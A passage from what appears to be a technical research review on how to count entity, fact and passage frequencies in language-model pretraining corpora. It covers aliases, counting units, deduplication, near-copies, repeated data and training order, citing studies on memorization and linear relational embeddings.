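Rohweder and colleagues drop a fact if its subject or object never appears in the corpus, but keep it with a count of zero if both appear and never co-occur. This is a sensible compromise for string counts, because two names that both appear in the corpus can easily have a true co-occurrence count of zero.

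### When aliases matter

As explained in the first section, a correlation doesn't change if the counts miss the same fraction of mentions for every item. Aliases therefore matter only if their share of mentions differs between items by an amount that is large compared with the spread of the counts.

Suppose a search for canonical names misses a varying share of mentions, so that the base-10 log counts have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a factor of about 1.6 in the raw counts. If the true log counts have a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible for relations that range from dozens of co-occurrences to hundreds of thousands, the reliability of the measured log counts is 1 / (1 + 0.04), or 0.96. A true correlation of 0.82 would then be measured as 0.80. If the items are all similarly common and the true log counts have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the reliability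 falls to 0.69 and the measured correlation to 0.68.

Counting only the canonical name is therefore usually good enough for a study that compares relations across a wide range of frequencies and uses canonical names in its prompts. Aliases matter more when a study compares similarly common entities, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* does with Germany and France. They also matter if the prompts use nicknames or abbreviations. The researcher should then report the frequency of the name used in the prompt as well as the total for all the entity's names.

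Ambiguous names are the bigger problem, because they can inflate a count by far more than a factor of 1.6. An alias should be included only if a sample of its matches shows that it nearly always refers to the right entity. "Sakartvelo" would pass this test for the country of Georgia, but "City of Light" would fail it for Buffalo because the phrase usually refers to Paris.

RedirectQA can't show how much ambiguity weakens the correlation, because it leaves out most ambiguous names. Nishida and colleagues excluded entities that shared a canonical name with another entity in Wikidata, and alternative names that matched the label of an existing entity. A plain string count also includes other things with the same name, so it would probably correlate less strongly than the surface frequency in the table.

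### Testing internal representations

Both studies of frequency measured whether a model answers correctly, but a model can answer correctly without representing the relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo names the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the causality score for that relation is only 44%. Results about correct answers may therefore not show how names affect an LRE.

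Sakata and colleagues found that names do affect internal representations. They examined five models' hidden states at the last token of a name and measured how well states for the same entity cluster together, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. For ambiguous names, Llama 2 7B scored 0.38 before its first layer and 0.87 at layer 8. For example, its representations of the country Georgia and the American state are mixed together at first but clearly separate by layer 8. For entities with several names, the score at layer 8 was lower, at 0.81. It dropped to about 0.5 when an entity's names had little in common, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

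Rohweder and colleagues found much more name confusion in Olmo 3. Its top association with the actor Rolf Thommessen was the beginning of "whistleblower", which fits the Norwegian law firm Thommessen. For the star rho01 Cnc, the associations were about machining, because CNC also refers to computer-controlled manufacturing.

The amount of context probably explains much of the difference. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and used the second copy, so the model had already processed everything around the name. They also used the correct entity labels to find the dimensions that best separate the entities. Rohweder and colleagues used the short prompt "Rolf Thommessen is known for", which has too little context to show which Thommessen it refers to. LRE prompts give similarly little context about the subject, so ambiguous names probably affect LRE scores too.

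An experiment could combine the existing designs to connect names, counts and model internals. It would start with Merullo and colleagues' relations and take alternative names for each subject from Wikipedia's redirects. It would then count how often each name co-occurs with the answer in the training sequences, and how often the entity co-occurs with the answer under any name. The entity linker would only need to process sequences that a string search had found, which would reduce computation.

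The researcher would then fit an LRE on canonical names and apply it to hidden states from the other names. They can score each name separately by how highly the LRE ranks the model's own answer, as Rohweder and colleagues did for individual facts. The partial correlations from RedirectQA would show whether entity or surface frequency better predicts that score.

Fitting a separate LRE on the alternative names would give a sharper test. Suppose a relation's pairs co-occur 5,000 times across all names but only 50 times under the alternative ones. The threshold for a good LRE in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo is about 1,000, so the total is above it and the count for the alternative names is far below it. The LRE for the alternative names should work well if the model pools its exposure across names, and badly if it needs enough exposure to each name.

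The names would need careful selection because some contain the answer. "The New York Times" includes the city where the newspaper has its headquarters, so a lower score for "NYT" could reflect the missing clue rather than the abbreviation's lower frequency. The experiment needs no new training and only modest compute. Rohweder and colleagues' full pipeline took about 35 hours on a single GPU for seven models, plus 1,200 CPU core-hours for the corpus counts.

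## Whether to count occurrences, training sequences or documents

Suppose a search for "Georgia" returns fifty matches, all about the country. They could come from fifty news stories that each mention it once, or from one travel guide that mentions it fifty times. The occurrence count is 50 in both cases, but the document count is 50 for the news stories and 1 for the guide. If the guide is 10,000 tokens long and mentions Georgia throughout, its training sequence count is 5 or 6, because it spans that many Pythia sequences.

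Researchers have used several units to measure how often a fact appeared in a model's pretraining corpus. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, and Christoph and colleagues counted sentences. Merullo and colleagues counted training sequences for OLMo but documents for GPT-J. Gottesman and colleagues mention earlier work that used the frequencies of short strings of words.

### How strongly words cluster

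The choice of unit matters even for rare names, because words tend to repeat within a document. If writers scattered words at random, a rare name would almost never appear twice in the same document. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this repetition by splitting Associated Press news stories in half and checking which halves contained a given word. In the 1990 stories, 1,143 had "hostages" in the first half, and 638 of those (56%) also had it in the second. Only 1.5% of all 78,487 stories had the word in the second half, so about 17 stories would have had it in both if the halves were independent.

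Other words from the same year cluster to very different degrees:

| Word | Share of all stories with the word in the second half | Share among stories that also have it in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.06% | 90% |
| Noriega | 0.8% | 71% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% |

Church found that a word's frequency strongly affects whether it appears in a news story but has almost no effect on whether it then appears again in that story. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, for example, but "Kennedy" is more than five times as likely to recur. Distinctive surnames and technical terms recur often, while ordinary first names and function words don't. Words that tended to recur within stories in one year of news also tended to do so in another.

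This makes occurrence counts hard to compare across words. Suppose that each mention of Noriega in a story has a 75% chance of leading to another, and each "except" has a 5% chance. Stories that contain the word then average 4 mentions for Noriega and 1.05 for "except". If the two words appear in equally many stories, the occurrence count for Noriega is nearly four times as high, a difference of 0.58 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Because this error varies from word to word, it can change a correlation, which an error equal for every word would not do.

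Clustering is just as uneven in web text. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) finds that "new stdclass", a phrase from computer code, and "wonderful moment" cluster very differently in OpenWebText, although they occur a similar number of times. One measure it describes is the average number of uses per document, counting only documents that use the term at least twice. For a term that appears once, twice and ten times in three documents, that average is (2 + 10) / 2, or 6.

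Frequency is somewhat related to clustering. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) measured the gaps between successive uses of a word and found that the word's semantic class explained 32% of the variation in how clustered it was, while its log frequency explained 26%. A study that compares only people may therefore find fairly similar clustering for every name, but one that compares people with countries or colors probably won't.

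### The number of contexts and reading speed

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human readers. People recognize common words faster than rare ones, and the usual explanation was that each encounter with a word strengthens the memory of it. *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times* (Adelman, Brown and Quesada, 2006) tested whether a word's contextual diversity, the number of documents containing it, predicts reading speed better than its occurrence count.

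The study used six sets of response times, from people who read words aloud or decided whether a string of letters was a word, and counts from three corpora, for a total of 18 analyses. In all 18, the document count improved predictions of response time after accounting for the occurrence count and properties such as word length. The occurrence count improved predictions beyond the document count in only six, and in those six a higher count went with *slower* responses.

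Occurrence counts can be noisy, because a passage that repeats an obscure word 25 times adds 25 to the occurrence count but only one to the document count. To test whether this noise explained why the document count did better, Adelman and colleagues repeatedly split each corpus into random halves. Occurrence counts in one half predicted occurrence counts in the other slightly better than document counts did, so the document count was not just a less noisy estimate of frequency.

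Later work mostly supports the finding. *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing* (Norman, Taylor and Rodd, 2025) reviewed 145 experiments. In tasks that involve recognizing or producing a word's form, 81 reports showed an advantage for words that appear in more varied contexts, 20 showed no effect and none showed a disadvantage. Results for tasks about a word's meaning were mixed. The advantage of document counts over occurrence counts is also modest. They typically explain 1 to 4% more of the variation.

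The review also finds that measures of how much the contexts differ predict behavior better than a count of contexts. For example, "perjury" and "horrific" appear in similar numbers of documents, but "perjury" appears almost only in discussions of legal proceedings. By the same reasoning, fifty pages of one sports results service may be worth less than fifty unrelated articles. There is also no settled definition of a context. Norman and colleagues list measures whose contexts range from a few neighboring words to the entire works of an author.

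### Whether clustering matters to a language model

These results don't settle which unit suits a pretraining corpus, because a language model doesn't learn the way a reader does. But there is reason to expect repeats within a sequence to affect the model less than the first occurrence. During training, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it in the sequence. If "Tbilisi" has already appeared, the model can often predict its next appearance by copying, which makes the prediction error and the resulting change to its weights small.

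*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) studies a broader version of this idea by examining whether the length of training sequences affects how much a model stores in its weights and how much it relies on the text in its context. According to the paper, informative context during training shifts learning away from the weights.

The argument applies mainly to the repeated name itself. A travel guide that mentions Georgia fifty times surrounds each mention with different text about the country, which the model still has to predict. If we count sequences, the guide adds only five or six exposures, which may be right for learning the name but too low for learning about the country.

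Direct tests on language models are scarce, and their results conflict. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) examined what predicts how well and how steadily models learn to predict individual tokens. A token's frequency explained far more than the diversity of its contexts, which had an extremely small effect. Diverse contexts made learning slightly harder, as they seem to for young children, which is the opposite of their effect in adult readers. However, this study concerned single tokens, and a model can learn to predict a token without learning any facts about what it names.

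*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) addresses the question more directly for facts. It trained two existing models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on new facts. Some models were trained on the same sentence repeated many times in two formats, and others on restatements of the fact, questions and answers about it, and examples of what follows from it.

After training on repeated sentences, the models often gave answers that were only approximately right. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, compared with 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Further repetition kept accuracy high on questions that asked for the fact or a paraphrase of it, but did not consistently improve accuracy on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others.

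Variety therefore seems to matter for using a fact, even if repetition is enough for reciting it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the varied examples also spelled out implications that the repeated sentence didn't state. It also added facts to models that had already been pretrained, which may learn differently from a model in pretraining.

### Comparing documents with sequences

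The most direct comparison of two units on a pretraining corpus is between WIMBD's document counts and batch search's sequence counts, which agreed closely for the final OLMo checkpoint (*r* = 0.99, slope 0.94). Merullo and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to documents being longer than sequences, so a document count includes pairs of names that never appeared in the same training sequence.

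The two counts can differ in either direction, as these cases show:

| Text | Pair counted by document | Pair counted by sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A short article that names Georgia and Tbilisi together | 1 | 1 |
| A long report that names each once, in different sequences | 1 | 0 |
| A history book that names both in each of ten sequences | 1 | 10 |
| Two unrelated short pages that share a sequence, one naming each | 0 | 1 |

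The slope of 0.94 is the net result of all these cases, so the individual differences may be larger than 6%. These differences evidently cancel out or are small for most pairs, so either unit should give almost the same correlation with causality across Merullo and colleagues' relations. Researchers who need only the final count can use the document index.

The agreement between document and sequence counts is weaker evidence for rare pairs, because a correlation computed on raw counts depends almost entirely on the most common items. In an invented example, four pairs have document counts of 10, 20, 50 and 100,000 and sequence counts of 1, 30, 5 and 94,000. The correlation between the raw counts is 1.00, although the two counts differ by a factor of 1.5 to 10 for the three rare pairs. Among those three, the correlation between the log counts is 0.40.

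A single long document can also distort counts most when the pairs are rare. A star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times on average in Dolma. A catalog of 500 stars that spans many sequences adds one to the document count of every star-constellation pair it contains, even if the constellation's name appears only in an index at the end. The sequence count leaves out pairs whose names are too far apart to share a sequence. Because the catalog raises document counts across the whole relation, averaging over the relation's pairs doesn't remove the error.

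The result for pairs also doesn't carry over to corpora with longer documents. Suppose a document mentions two names once each, *d* tokens apart, and the training code cuts the text at random points into sequences of 2,048 tokens. For distances below 2,048, the chance that a cut separates the names is *d* / 2,048. Names 123 tokens apart end up in different sequences about 6% of the time, and names 1,024 tokens apart half the time. Names can be farther apart in books and legal documents than in short web pages.

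Batch search records every appearance of a name, so a history book that mentions Tbilisi 900 times adds 900 to the city's occurrence count but only one to its document count. The correlations of 0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for objects are apparently based on occurrences, whereas the 0.82 for subject-object pairs is based on sequences. The correlation for pairs could therefore be higher partly because they were counted in a different unit. Counting each name once per sequence would test this.

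### How the unit changes a threshold

The unit also changes the threshold for a good LRE, which Merullo and colleagues define as the average count above which the mean causality score exceeds 0.9. Their figures for the two larger models conflict. The abstract gives about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J, but the results table gives 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 1,097 for GPT-J. The two models are probably swapped in the abstract, since the poster and plot labels match the table.

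The swap matters for the unit because OLMo's counts are in sequences and GPT-J's are in documents. Multiplying GPT-J's threshold by 0.94 converts it roughly into sequences:

| | Abstract | Table of results |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, in sequences | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| GPT-J, in documents | 2,000 | 1,097 |
| GPT-J, converted to sequences | 1,880 | 1,031 |
| GPT-J's threshold divided by OLMo-7B's, before conversion | 2.00 | 0.55 |
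| The same ratio after conversion | 1.88 | 0.52 |

Using the abstract's figures, the counting unit accounts for 120 of the 1,000 co-occurrences that separate the models, or 12% of the gap. Using the table's figures, it accounts for none of the gap, because GPT-J already has the lower threshold and converting that threshold to sequences lowers it further.

This conversion assumes that the slope of 0.94 applies to raw counts. If it applies to logarithms instead, and the line passes through the origin, 2,000 documents correspond to about 1,270 sequences. The difference in units would then explain roughly three-quarters of the gap in the abstract. It would still widen the gap in the table, because 1,097 documents would become about 720 sequences.

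The slope was also measured on Dolma, whose documents are shorter than the Pile's. With Llama 2's tokenizer, the Pile's documents average about 1,800 tokens, compared with about 700 in the Dolma sample that infini-gram indexes. A document count of the Pile therefore probably includes more pairs that never appear together in one training sequence. The choice of unit could explain the whole gap in the abstract only if GPT-J's count in sequences were half its count in documents. This seems unlikely for pairs such as a country and its capital, which writers usually mention close together.

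The choice of unit can't explain all the differences between thresholds. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo has a threshold of 4,447 sequences, 2.2 times that of OLMo-7B, which is also counted in sequences. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may need less exposure, but note that three models are too few to be sure. Each threshold's exact position also depends on which relations are in the dataset, because so few relations are near it.

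Recounting the Pile would give a better answer than any conversion. EleutherAI's pre-shuffled version contains the sequences the Pythia models trained on, so a researcher could run batch search over it and compare the results with WIMBD's document counts for the same pairs. GPT-J's sequences had different boundaries, but the comparison would show how much the unit matters in a corpus with long documents. Fitting LREs to Pythia would also give a threshold for a model trained on the Pile, in the same unit as OLMo's.

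## Whether duplicates and repeated passes count once or every time

In the invented corpus about Georgia, D3 is an exact copy of D1. Counting it gives two sequences that contain both "Georgia" and "Tbilisi", and leaving it out gives one. In a real corpus the same choice affects millions of documents, and the count also depends on which version of the text a researcher uses. The corpus that developers publish may contain copies. They may deduplicate it (remove the copies), then train on the result more than once or repeat some sources more often than others. A page could appear twice in the published corpus, once in the deduplicated version and three times in training.

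### Copies in published corpora

Elazar and colleagues looked for exact copies by hashing each document into a short code and comparing the codes, since identical texts always get the same code. Accidental matches between different texts were apparently not a problem, because a second run with a different random seed gave the same counts for all of the more than 7 billion codes.

In the Pile, 139 million of the 211 million documents have at least one exact copy, forming 64.6 million groups of identical text. Removing all but one document from each group would leave about 136 million, so roughly a third of the documents are redundant. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to the Pile's builders deliberately including some sources several times.

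C4 has no exact copies because its builders removed them. It still contains many template-generated pages, such as those of a reverse phone lookup service, that differ in little more than the phone number. Hashing can't detect these near-duplicates, because changing one character changes the hash.

The Pile's copies also complicate the previous section's comparison between GPT-J and OLMo-7B. GPT-J's count includes them, whereas the builders of OLMo's corpus had already removed exact copies. The average distinct document appears about 1.55 times in the Pile. Dividing by 1.55 reduces GPT-J's threshold from 1,097 documents to about 710 distinct ones, or from the abstract's figure of 2,000 to about 1,290. The right correction for a particular fact could be quite different, since the copies come mainly from the sources that the Pile's builders repeated.

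### How developers remove copies

*Dolma* (2024) describes three rounds of exact matching on OLMo's first corpus. The first removed 53.2% of documents because another document had the same web address. The second removed 14.9% of the rest, which were empty or identical to another document. Together, the first two rounds left about 40% of the original documents. The third removed 18.7% of paragraphs as repeats, such as the byline under all of an author's articles.

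All three rounds used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that start at zero. For each text, the program computes several hash codes, each pointing to one bit. If all of those bits are already one, the program treats the text as a copy and drops it. Otherwise it sets them to one. The filter never misses an exact copy, but it occasionally drops a new text because earlier texts set the same bits.

Removing duplicate paragraphs can change a count without removing any documents. If a hundred travel articles end with the same paragraph about Tbilisi, the deduplicated corpus contains the paragraph once, and the other 99 articles may no longer mention the city.

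*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reviews two methods that also catch partial copies. One uses a suffix array, the sorted list behind infini-gram, in which copies of a passage are in neighboring rows. The method compares these rows and removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

The other method, MinHash, finds documents that are similar overall. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Computing this for every pair of documents would take far too long, so the program hashes every run and keeps only the smallest hash from each document. Every run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two documents' smallest hashes match only if both contain that run. The chance of a match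 therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, and the fraction of matches across many hash functions gives a good estimate of it.

SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama with 627 billion tokens, is a typical case. Its builders removed documents whose similarity to another document, measured on 13-token runs, was above 0.8. This cut the corpus by 49.6%, according to *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026). A document of 1,000 tokens has 988 such runs, and each changed token affects 13 of them. Deduplication therefore removes a copy with eight scattered changes (similarity 0.81) but keeps one with nine (0.79). In a text of 100 tokens, a single change near the middle lowers the similarity to 0.74, so a copy of a short text can stay in the corpus after one edit.

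The table shows what each method would do with a second version of a 1,000-token article:

| Second version | Hash of the whole document | Suffix array, 50 tokens | MinHash, similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | removes it | removes it | removes it |
| One word changed near the middle | keeps it | removes all but the changed word | removes it |
| Nine words changed, evenly spread | keeps it | removes the text between changes | keeps it |
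| New article quoting 100 tokens | keeps it | removes the quotation | keeps it |
| Same content in other words | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

### What the model read

Deduplicated text often goes through training more than once. Half of the 16 Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile that EleutherAI had deduplicated with MinHash. Biderman and colleagues explain that this version has about 207 billion tokens but the models still trained on 300 billion, so training covered the deduplicated text about one and a half times.

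The larger OLMo 2 models also trained on some of their data more than once. Most of the pretraining data comes from DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web pages that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts at 3.71 trillion tokens and 2.95 billion documents. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as the top tenth, by a quality classifier, of an already deduplicated web corpus. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on the whole mix once, or 4 trillion tokens. The 13-billion model trained on 5 trillion tokens (1.2 passes) and the 32-billion model on 6 trillion (1.5 passes).

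An index of the mix therefore gives counts that are a third too low for the 32-billion model. For common strings this is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect a correlation within that model, but it can affect a comparison between models. Suppose corpus counts put the threshold for a good LRE at 1,500 co-occurrences for the 7-billion model and 1,000 for the 32-billion one. The larger model would seem to need less exposure, but after correcting for its extra half pass, both thresholds would be 1,500.

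For a rare string, the factor that converts corpus counts to training counts isn't constant. If training stops halfway through the second pass, a name that appears in only one document goes through training either once or twice, depending on where that document is in the order.

Upsampling, which means including chosen documents more than once, causes a less regular error. According to *Olmo 3*, its developers assembled a pool of 9 trillion tokens, built new tools to deduplicate text at that scale, and drew a mix of 6 trillion tokens from it by what they call quality-aware upsampling. This gives more exposure to a fact that appears mainly in documents the method favors than to one that appears mainly in forum posts. If two facts each have 1,000 co-occurrences in the deduplicated pool, and the mix includes the documents for one of them three times, the model trains on 3,000 statements of that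 fact and at most 1,000 of the other.

A researcher studying Olmo 3 should therefore count in the final mix rather than the pool. The mix also leaves out some small but valuable sources, which the developers saved for midtraining, a later stage. Batch search avoids these problems because it searches the batches the model was trained on, including every repeat.

### What a near-copy adds

Counting every repeat assumes that each copy adds as much as the one before and that a near-copy adds nothing, or at least that both errors are small. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested the assumption about near-copies. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens and hid ten copies of each in one of 100 public-domain books. They then trained CroissantLLM, an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the books for one pass.

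A membership inference attack, which uses a model's predictions to infer whether a sequence was in its training data, measured what the model had memorized. The attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a sequence from the training data above one that wasn't there, so guessing would give 0.5. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90. The original plus nine versions with 4 of the 100 tokens changed gave 0.87. With 32 tokens changed, the AUC was 0.68, and with the original alone it was 0.59.

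An AUC doesn't show how many copies a near-copy is worth, so the revised study from 2026 converts it. Shilov and colleagues continued the pretraining of four small models, inserting one exact copy, then two, and so on, and recorded the AUC each time. They then looked up how many exact copies would give the same AUC as a set of near-copies, and worked out the value of a single near-copy:

| Change to the copy | Value in exact copies |
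|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges cover the different models, and the single values are for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Preserving a passage's meaning mattered little. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which spoils its sense, was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases were worth more when they shared more four-token runs with the original.

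These results concern particular strings of 100 tokens, so they don't show how well a near-copy or a paraphrase teaches a fact. The models were also small and had finished pretraining before the experiment. Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch may depend more on meaning.

Near-copies are common enough to affect counts. In the 2024 version, the researchers sampled 2,000 sequences that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the part of the Pile without copyright problems. Almost 30% had a near-copy with at most 4 of 100 tokens changed, and 10% had more near-copies than exact copies. These figures are minimums because the search covered only sequences that themselves occur at least twice.

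In SlimPajama, sequences with about 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Each of these near-copies counts as 0.6 to 1.0 exact copies, so the total exposure is equivalent to 3,400 to 5,000 exact copies, while an exact search would find only 1,000. Removing repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each sequence. But the researchers chose sequences they expected to have many near-copies, and a random passage would have far fewer.

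### Why one more copy can add almost nothing

Counterfactual memorization measures what a single document adds. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document *x* as

mem(*x*) = accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly. The study trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles, so roughly 100 models trained on any given article and 300 didn't.

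About 38,000 articles had at least one near-copy. Among these, the correlation between the number of near-copies and counterfactual memorization was −0.39. Near-copies can lower this measure without weakening memorization, because a model trained without an article may still have trained on its near-copies and so predict the article well. Each model trained on a quarter of the data, so if an article had *k* near-copies, a model trained without it had a 1 − 0.75^*k* chance of having trained on at least one of them. That is 25% for one near-copy, 76% for five and 94% for ten. With ten, the models trained with the article and those trained without it have seen almost the same text, so the difference between the two groups nearly disappears.

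An automatically written article about new stock options, one of many from the same template, had a counterfactual memorization score of 0.04, while a recipe for Chinese pork soup scored 0.58. Counterfactual memorization reflects the effect of removing one copy. Measures of how much training text a model reproduces give the opposite result, because they reflect the total effect of all copies, which grows as copies are added.

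Taking the logarithm of a count already accounts for some of this. A second copy raises the base-10 logarithm by 0.30, but a 101st copy raises it by only 0.004.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a training article improved predictions on a different article that the models hadn't trained on. Their examples can be compared with the values in the table above by dividing this gain by the gain on the training article itself:

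| Second article | Gain on the training article | Gain on the second article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text at another web address | 0.378 | 0.378 | 100% |
| Almost identical agency story about Benedict XVI | 0.165 | 0.121 | 73% |
| Slightly reworded report of a hockey game | 0.144 | 0.067 | 47% |
| Another outlet's report of a turkey recall | 0.209 | 0.036 | 17% |

The gain falls as the wording diverges, even though each pair covers the same event. This agrees with the results on near-copies, though there are only four cases and the researchers chose them to show different levels of influence.

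### Repeated data and induction heads

Repeated text can also change how a model works inside. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns by copying, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed them as a basis for much of what models learn from their context. If "Saakadze" followed "Giorgi" earlier in a text and "Giorgi" appears again, an induction head attends to "Saakadze" and makes it more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of words, even one the model never saw together in training.

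In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a smaller set that the model read repeatedly. That 10% could be 1% of the data repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. With 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as one with 340 million. The researchers suggest that a model can't memorize a large set it reads only a few times, and that memorizing a tiny set takes little of its capacity, but that a medium-sized set can be memorized and takes up much of its capacity. Training still favors this because it can lower the overall loss, the average prediction error. In their rough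 example, memorizing the repeated 10% brings its loss to 0. If this raises the loss on the other 90% from 2.0 to 2.2, the overall loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0.

Repeated data hurt copying more than general prediction. When 3% of the tokens came from repeats, at the worst number of repeats, performance on new text dropped by at most as much as it would if the model were 15% smaller. On a test that repeats the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times, performance dropped to the level of a model with a third of the parameters. At the second appearance of "Dursley", a two-layer model trained on unique data gave the last piece of the name a probability of 92%, while one trained on repeats gave it 10%.

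Hernandez, Brown and colleagues also tested the heads directly by feeding the models a sequence of random tokens twice and measuring how strongly a head attended to the token to copy. On average, this prefix-matching score fell as much as it would in a model 32% smaller, although one passage of the paper gives a factor of two. The heads were disproportionately impaired only when repeats made up a small share of the data, and the researchers consider this evidence less conclusive than their results on copying.

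In a June 2026 follow-up, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with more modern training. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters and again took 10% of the tokens from repeats. The number of repeats that did the most harm was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At 155 repeats, the largest model did only as well as one trained on unique data with 67% of the computation. The main results concern prediction error, not induction heads.

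Their fitted curve implies that about eight repeats would do the most harm to a model with 7 billion parameters, but such a model is 20 times the size of their largest, and they caution against exact predictions at large sizes. Repeating the whole corpus evenly does much less harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to about four passes did almost no harm, so the one and a half passes used to train the largest OLMo 2 model are probably harmless.

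Repeats inside a training sequence help induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer models on datasets with different shares of sequences containing a repeated pair of words. The heads were stronger when more sequences had such repeats, and they didn't form in the data with the lowest share, 30%.

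The two findings are compatible. If a word pair repeats within one sequence, the model can predict the second appearance by looking back at the first, so training strengthens the heads that do this. The model can't look back at a document copied from a different sequence, so it can improve only by storing the text in its weights. A study that relates counts to induction heads therefore needs to count repeats within sequences separately from copies across sequences. None of these studies tested LREs, so whether copied documents help or harm the linear representation of a relation is still open.

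### Counting copies for passages and for facts

To explain why a model can recite a passage, a researcher should count every copy the model read in training, including repeated passes, and add near-copies at a lower weight. For GPT-Neo, a copy with 10 of 100 tokens changed has a weight of 0.65, so 100 exact copies and 200 such near-copies count as about 230 exact copies. The weights depend on the model and the kind of change, so it makes sense to report the exact and near-copy counts as well.

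Facts need a different count, because texts with similar wording often differ in content. Shilov and colleagues found that Wikipedia's articles on French communes follow almost the same template, with only the name and a few details changed. Each article is nearly another copy for memorizing the template, but it also states something new about a commune. A paraphrase adds little to the memory of a passage's wording but may state the same fact in full, which is why some researchers count paraphrases.

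The number of distinct passages that state a fact is therefore probably a better measure than the total including copies. The Qwen3 experiment in the previous section gives some support, since repeating one sentence didn't reliably help the models apply a fact. Extra copies may still help a model answer a question worded like the copied sentence, so a study that uses such questions should report both counts.

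A researcher can count distinct passages by running MinHash only on the passages that a search returns for one subject and object. Every passage then contains the same two names, so the program never merges passages about different communes. If a pair has 1,000 co-occurrences and 600 of them are one news agency story on 600 websites, the distinct count is 401, which is 0.40 lower on a base-10 logarithmic scale. As with aliases, removing copies changes a correlation only if some relations have a much larger share of copies than others. This is likely when one relation appears mostly in syndicated news and another mostly in reference works.

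The two sets of Pythia models could be used to test whether duplicates help linear representations form, without any new training. For each size, one model was trained on the standard Pile and another on the deduplicated version. A researcher could fit LREs for the same relations in both. If duplicates help, relations whose facts appear mostly in duplicated documents should have lower causality scores in the deduplicated model, while relations with few duplicates should score about the same in both.

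## Whether it matters when the content was read

A model can read about two facts equally often but at different points in training. Suppose it reads 100 passages about Georgia's capital, all near the start, and 100 about Armenia's capital, all near the end. A search of the whole corpus finds 100 passages for each. Whether the model represents the two facts equally well depends on how much it forgets and on whether it learns better at some stages of training than at others.

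### From a passage to a training step

To compute a cumulative count, a researcher needs the step at which the model read each passage. For Pythia, this can be found by dividing the passage's sequence number by 1,024, because every size of model read the same sequences in the same order, 1,024 per step. Sequence number 5,000,000 (counting from zero) was in the 4,883rd batch, so the checkpoint from step 5,000 had read it but the one from step 4,000 hadn't.

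OLMo's training code shuffles all the sequences at once. MaxText, a library for training language models, reproduces this order, and its source code shows that the shuffle depends only on a random seed and the pass number, so anyone who has both can rebuild the order. The sequences of a long document are scattered over the whole run, so the document can't be assigned to a single training step. The LMEnt models were trained on the corpus in a new order on each pass, so each chunk appeared at six different steps in a six-pass run.

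A whole-corpus count is wrong for any checkpoint before the last. Merullo and colleagues tested eight OLMo checkpoints, the first after 41 billion tokens and the last after about 2 trillion, so the first had read only about a fiftieth of the data. If the shuffle spreads a pair's co-occurrences evenly, this is what the first checkpoint has read:

| Co-occurrences in the whole corpus | Expected after 41 billion tokens | Chance that the model has read none |
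|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 50,000 | about 1,000 | practically 0 |

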